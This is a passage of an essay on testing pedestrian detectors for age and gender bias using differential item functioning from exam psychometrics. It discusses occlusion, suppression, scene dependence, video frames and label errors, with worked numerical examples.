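The studies so far vary in how closely they resemble an exam. In this table, "matched on" means whatever made members of the two groups comparable:

| Study | Held fixed | Matched on | Varied |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETS exams with Mantel-Haenszel | The question | Total score | Candidates' group |
| Golden Rule settlement | The question | Nothing | Candidates' race |
| Brandão | Photographs | Nothing | Age, gender, detector |
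| Li and colleagues | Trained detectors | Nothing | Age, gender, time of day, contrast, weather |
| Kogure and colleagues | Photographs | Nothing | Age, input size, training mix |
| Pathiraja and colleagues | Detector, town, random settings | Distance (roughly) or box area | Body size, gender, skin tone, fog |
| Gannamaneni and colleagues, first experiment | Network, position of the figure | Distance | Figure, direction it faced |
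| Khoshkdahan and colleagues | Photographs | Nothing, but with a repeat on large figures only | Posture, hidden joints, detector, threshold |
| Stewart and colleagues | Prompts | Estimated ability | Developer of the language model |
| Xu and colleagues | Each person's record apart from sex | The same person | Recorded sex, prediction model |

No study that used photographs of real children matched the children with adults of the same size in the image. Xu and colleagues made the closest match by comparing each person with a copy whose recorded sex they had changed. Changing a photographed adult into a child is much harder.

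### A different image for every pedestrian

A detector with fixed weights stays the same for every pedestrian, as an exam question does for every candidate. But each pedestrian appears with a particular background, light and pose, and some of these make detection harder. If children appear in the harder conditions more often, the result is false DIF, as with posture and occlusion. Even if both groups appear in the same mix of conditions, the variation can hide real DIF.

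Suppose that half of all pedestrians of a given box height stand against a plain background and half against a cluttered one. The detector's log-odds of finding an adult are 3 against the plain background and −1 against the cluttered one, and its odds of finding a child are half as high in both cases. On the ETS scale, the penalty for children is −1.6, which is class C. An analyst who has no record of the background sees only the average detection rates, 61% for adults and 53% for children. These give an odds ratio of 1.38 instead of 2, and the penalty shrinks to −0.75, which is class A.

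This weakens the DIF test but does not invalidate it. Adding a measure of clutter to the logistic regression would reveal some of what the average hides. Sühr and colleagues also point out that machine learning researchers can alter an input and observe the effect on the same model. Unlike a pupil, who remembers a question, a detector with fixed weights is unchanged by earlier tests, so a researcher can paste one child into a hundred backgrounds and test each picture separately.

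### Training and updates

Unlike an exam question, a detector learns from pictures of people, and fewer of those pictures show children than adults. This doesn't invalidate a DIF test, which is meant to detect the effects of such a shortage. The test becomes unreliable only if the detector was trained on the test photographs, because it may then find people it would otherwise have missed. Using new photographs solves this problem.

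Updates cause more trouble, because a DIF result applies only to the version of the detector that was tested. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) lists such changes as a problem for psychometric models of AI, along with small numbers of AI systems and violated statistical assumptions. It argues that evaluators should publish the result for every item instead of only the averages.

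Saving a detector's result for each person would make its updates easier to check. Faster R-CNN missed 154 of the 591 children that Li and colleagues labelled. Suppose an updated version finds 40 of these but misses 20 whom the old version found. The miss rate falls from 26.1% to 22.7%. If a developer had only these two rates and treated them as coming from separate samples, the difference would be 1.4 standard errors, which could easily be chance. With both versions' results for each child, the developer could compare the 40 newly found with the 20 newly missed. That difference is 2.6 standard errors, which is much less likely to be chance. A developer can therefore deal with updates by saving individual results and repeating the test after each one.

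### Pedestrians who hide each other

Unlike exam candidates, who answer a test item separately, pedestrians in an image can block one another from view. According to *Attribute-aware Pedestrian Detection in a Crowd* (2019), 48.8% of the annotated pedestrians in CityPersons overlap with another pedestrian.

A detector can also miss a person because someone else is close by. Detectors typically propose many overlapping boxes for each person, and a clean-up step called non-maximum suppression keeps the highest-scoring box and deletes others that overlap it too much, sometimes including a box that belongs to another person. *Learning non-maximum suppression* (2017) describes how, in crowded scenes, deleting every box that touches a higher-scoring one removes many correct detections, while a more lenient rule keeps more of them but also lets through more false positives.

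Lowering the confidence threshold doesn't help much. In *Repulsion Loss* (2017), about 61% of the misses among partly hidden pedestrians involved overlap with another pedestrian. Lowering the threshold far enough to allow five times as many false positives raised that share to 69%, because the extra detections were mostly of other people.

Suppression that deletes boxes with more than 50% overlap can spare a child walking beside an adult but remove one of two adults walking together. If the child is two-thirds as tall as the adult and their boxes have the same proportions, the child's box has 44% of the area of the adult's, so they overlap by 44% even if the child's box lies entirely inside the adult's. Two adults with boxes 40 pixels wide, one of them 13 pixels to the side of the other, overlap by 51%, so one box would be deleted. With a 30% limit, the child's box in this example would be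 deleted too. Suppression could therefore widen an age gap or hide part of one, depending on the limit.

To tell whether the network or the clean-up rule caused a miss, a researcher can check if any proposed box matched the pedestrian before the clean-up. If one did, the fault lies in the clean-up rule, not in what the network extracts from a child's image.

### People who share a scene

People in the same photograph also share its light and weather, so the detector's results for them are not independent. Exam makers have a similar problem when several questions refer to one reading passage. *Item Parameter Recovery for the Two-Parameter Testlet Model with Different Estimation Methods* (2018) explains that answers to such questions tend to stay correlated even among candidates of equal ability. *Markov Network for Modeling Local Item Dependence in Cognitively Diagnostic Classification Models*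 (2017) describes how the testlet model accounts for this correlation by adding a term for each combination of candidate and passage.

An analyst could likewise add a term for each scene to the logistic regression:

log-odds of detection = β₀ + β₁M + β₂G + β₃MG + u

where u is the same for everyone in the scene. This suits shared light, which makes people in a scene easier or harder to find together. It doesn't suit suppression, where finding one person makes it less likely that the detector will find the neighbour.

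A simpler fix is to estimate uncertainty by resampling whole scenes instead of single pedestrians. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) did the equivalent for language models in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, resampling whole families of models because models from one family tend to get similar scores.

The age gap that Li and colleagues found for Faster R-CNN would remain significant after this correction. It is about 21 times its standard error, and would still be over 10 times if dependence quadrupled the variance. The gender gap at night is less certain. The published rates imply about 1,700 male and 1,580 female pedestrians at night. Five of the six significant gaps would remain significant if dependence doubled the variance, but only two would if it tripled. The actual effect of dependence may be smaller, because men and women in the same photograph share the same light, so some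 of the dependence cancels out.

### Successive frames of video

A camera on a car photographs the same pedestrian many times a second. If an analyst counts every frame as a new person, 20 children filmed for 50 frames each become 1,000 observations, and the standard errors are far too small. Counting frames also gives more weight to people who stand still in view than to people who cross quickly.

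Measures of effect size don't solve this, because 20 children are a small sample however long the film is, and a large effect could appear just by chance, because of which children were filmed.

Recording one result per person solves this problem, but it requires a definition of success over several frames. Suppose a detector misses adults in 10% of frames and children in 30%. If misses in successive frames were independent, the chance of missing someone five times in a row would be 0.001% for an adult and 0.24% for a child. If the detector missed the same people every time, perhaps because of their clothes, those chances would be 10% and 30%. The gap per frame is the same in both cases, although the danger is very different. It would be more useful to count a success when the detector finds the person in, say, three successive frames while the car still has room to stop.

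### False alarms without an age

Fairness studies often compare both miss rates and false-positive rates between groups. Li and colleagues left out false-positive rates, partly because false alarms have no age or gender. They had also labelled only clearly visible pedestrians, so a correct detection of an unlabelled person could have counted as a false alarm.

A DIF test can ignore false positives because it uses only the results for real pedestrians, just as an exam analysis uses only the answers of real candidates. But ignoring them makes comparisons between detectors less reliable. A detector that draws boxes almost everywhere will find nearly all adults and nearly all children, so the gap between the two detection rates will be small in percentage points, but it would make a car brake constantly. Testers can correct for this by comparing detectors at thresholds that give the same number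 of false positives per image.

### Guessed ages and missing labels

Exam candidates can state their own age and sex, but annotators have to guess a pedestrian's from a picture. If annotators had mislabelled 1% of the 19,524 adults as children, about 195 of the 591 "children" would be adults. If Faster R-CNN missed those adults at the usual rate, its miss rate for the real children would be 36%, not 26%. Errors like these weaken the test and usually make a gap look smaller, unless the mislabelled adults are also unusually hard to see.

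Missing labels are a more serious problem. No statistical method can measure an age gap among people whose age nobody recorded, so the DIF test cannot work for small or heavily hidden pedestrians, who lack these labels.

Annotators can use video to label pedestrians who are too small to judge in a single frame. A pedestrian who is 25 pixels high in one frame may be 100 pixels high a few seconds later, when an annotator can see whether it is a child. The annotator can then follow the same person back through the earlier frames and label those too. For people who never come close to the camera, researchers would need staged scenes with volunteers of known age, or a simulator.

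### Dropping a question and repairing a detector

Test developers can easily drop a question that shows DIF from a 60-question exam. Removing it may even improve the matching for the remaining questions, because the Mantel-Haenszel procedure assumes that every question except the one being tested is free of DIF, as *Item Response Theory* (2021) notes.

A carmaker can't simply drop the pedestrian detector from a car. Someone who thought of the photographs as the test questions might drop the ones in which the detector misses children, but that would shrink the reported gap without making the car any safer.

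The detector therefore needs retraining or support from another system, depending on the cause. Tay, Woo and colleagues, in *A Conceptual Framework for Investigating and Mitigating Machine Learning Measurement Bias*, trace such faults either to the data or to the way the algorithm learns from them. If a detector was trained on too few pictures of children, it needs more varied ones. If children are too small in the image, a sharper camera might help more. If suppression deletes the boxes around children, an engineer can change that rule without retraining the detector.

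A second detector can also help, but it may make the gap look worse when measured by the odds ratio. Faster R-CNN misses 5.2% of adults and 26.1% of children, and MGAN misses 33.6% and 46.5%. If their misses were independent, a car that used both would miss 1.8% of adults and 12.1% of children. Compared with Faster R-CNN alone, the gap would fall from 21 points to 10, but the odds ratio would rise from 6.4 to 7.7. The two detectors probably miss many of the same people, so the benefit would be smaller, and the car would have to handle false alarms from both. I would still choose the pair if those false alarms were manageable, because it misses fewer people in both groups.

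Some designers of decision algorithms set a different threshold for each group. Suk and Han (2023), in *A Psychometric Framework for Evaluating Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, doubt this is justifiable if it makes the process seem less fair to the people it affects. A more basic obstacle for a detector is that it would have to identify a child in a box before determining whether the box contained anyone. An engineer could lower the threshold for all small boxes, but the lower threshold would also apply to distant adults and to false alarms of the same size.

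### The missing counterpart to DIF

In *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness*, Hutchinson and Mitchell (2019) compared the history of fairness in testing with current research on machine learning. They found that several supposedly new definitions of fairness dated from the 1970s, but that machine learning had no counterpart to DIF. They thought one would be useful because DIF had led exam makers to investigate the causes of bias.

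They treated a model's input features as the items and its output as the total score, whereas here the whole detector is the item. For a model that predicts whether people will repay a loan, they suggested comparing the incomes of different groups among people with the same predicted chance of repayment.

Applying differential item functioning inside a detector would mean comparing, for example, how strongly the network responds to the legs of children and adults with the same confidence score. This might help locate a fault, but the confidence score may itself be too low for children. Matching on it would then repeat the mistake of matching test candidates on an unfair total score.

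The gap was already narrower than Hutchinson and Mitchell believed. *Validity Arguments For Constructed Response Scoring Using Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications* (2025), a paper on the automatic marking of written answers, mentions a 2017 method called differential feature functioning. It also suggests running separate DIF analyses on human and machine scores and comparing the results. Someone testing a detector could compare its results in the same way with those of the people described earlier, who viewed briefly flashed images. If the viewers also miss children more often than adults with equally tall boxes, box height probably leaves out something that makes children harder to see.

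Suk and Han then supplied a direct counterpart, differential algorithmic functioning. An algorithm is free of it when

P(decision | W, group) = P(decision | W)

where W is a "fair" attribute, meaning one that ought to influence the decision. If the decision is whether to report a pedestrian and W is box height, this is the test for detectors described here. Suk and Han acknowledge that the condition can coincide with an existing one called conditional statistical parity. They add the distinction between uniform and non-uniform differences, and adapt the Mantel-Haenszel procedure and logistic regression to test for them.

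Suk and Han tried this on data from 11,532 American kindergarten pupils. An algorithm predicted which pupils would have to repeat the year, and W was a summary of six earlier test scores. When the threshold for recommending that a pupil repeat was a predicted probability of 0.40 or lower, the tests found differences by gender, race and ethnicity. Suk and Han conclude that a threshold above 0.40 can remove the problem. However, a higher threshold also leads to fewer recommendations, which makes any difference harder to detect. Similarly, a pedestrian detector that misses very few people in a small test could pass because there are too few misses to reveal a difference.

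### Borrowing the method but not the test

Sühr and colleagues argue that researchers should stop giving AI systems tests designed for humans. Such a test is calibrated to a particular human population, and its scores may mean something else for a language model. The trait it measures may not apply to the model either. On personality questionnaires, for example, some models choose the same option for a statement and its opposite. Their average is then near the middle of the scale, as human averages tend to be, even though the answers don't reflect personality.

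This objection doesn't apply to a DIF analysis of a pedestrian detector, because the detector is the measuring instrument and the people in the photographs are the subjects. Nobody gives the detector a human exam or claims it has a human trait. Sühr and colleagues themselves use measurement invariance to make their case, and want AI researchers to adopt the rigour of psychometrics.

Part of their warning still applies to detectors, because some borrowed methods come with cutoffs calibrated on exams. If a detector misses 1% of adults and 1.5% of equally visible children, the odds ratio is about 1.5, which ETS would class as negligible. That is a slight disadvantage when it affects one exam question among many, but on the road it means 5 more missed children in every 1,000. Developers can borrow the odds ratio, but they need to set their own limits based on how often a miss would lead to a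 collision.
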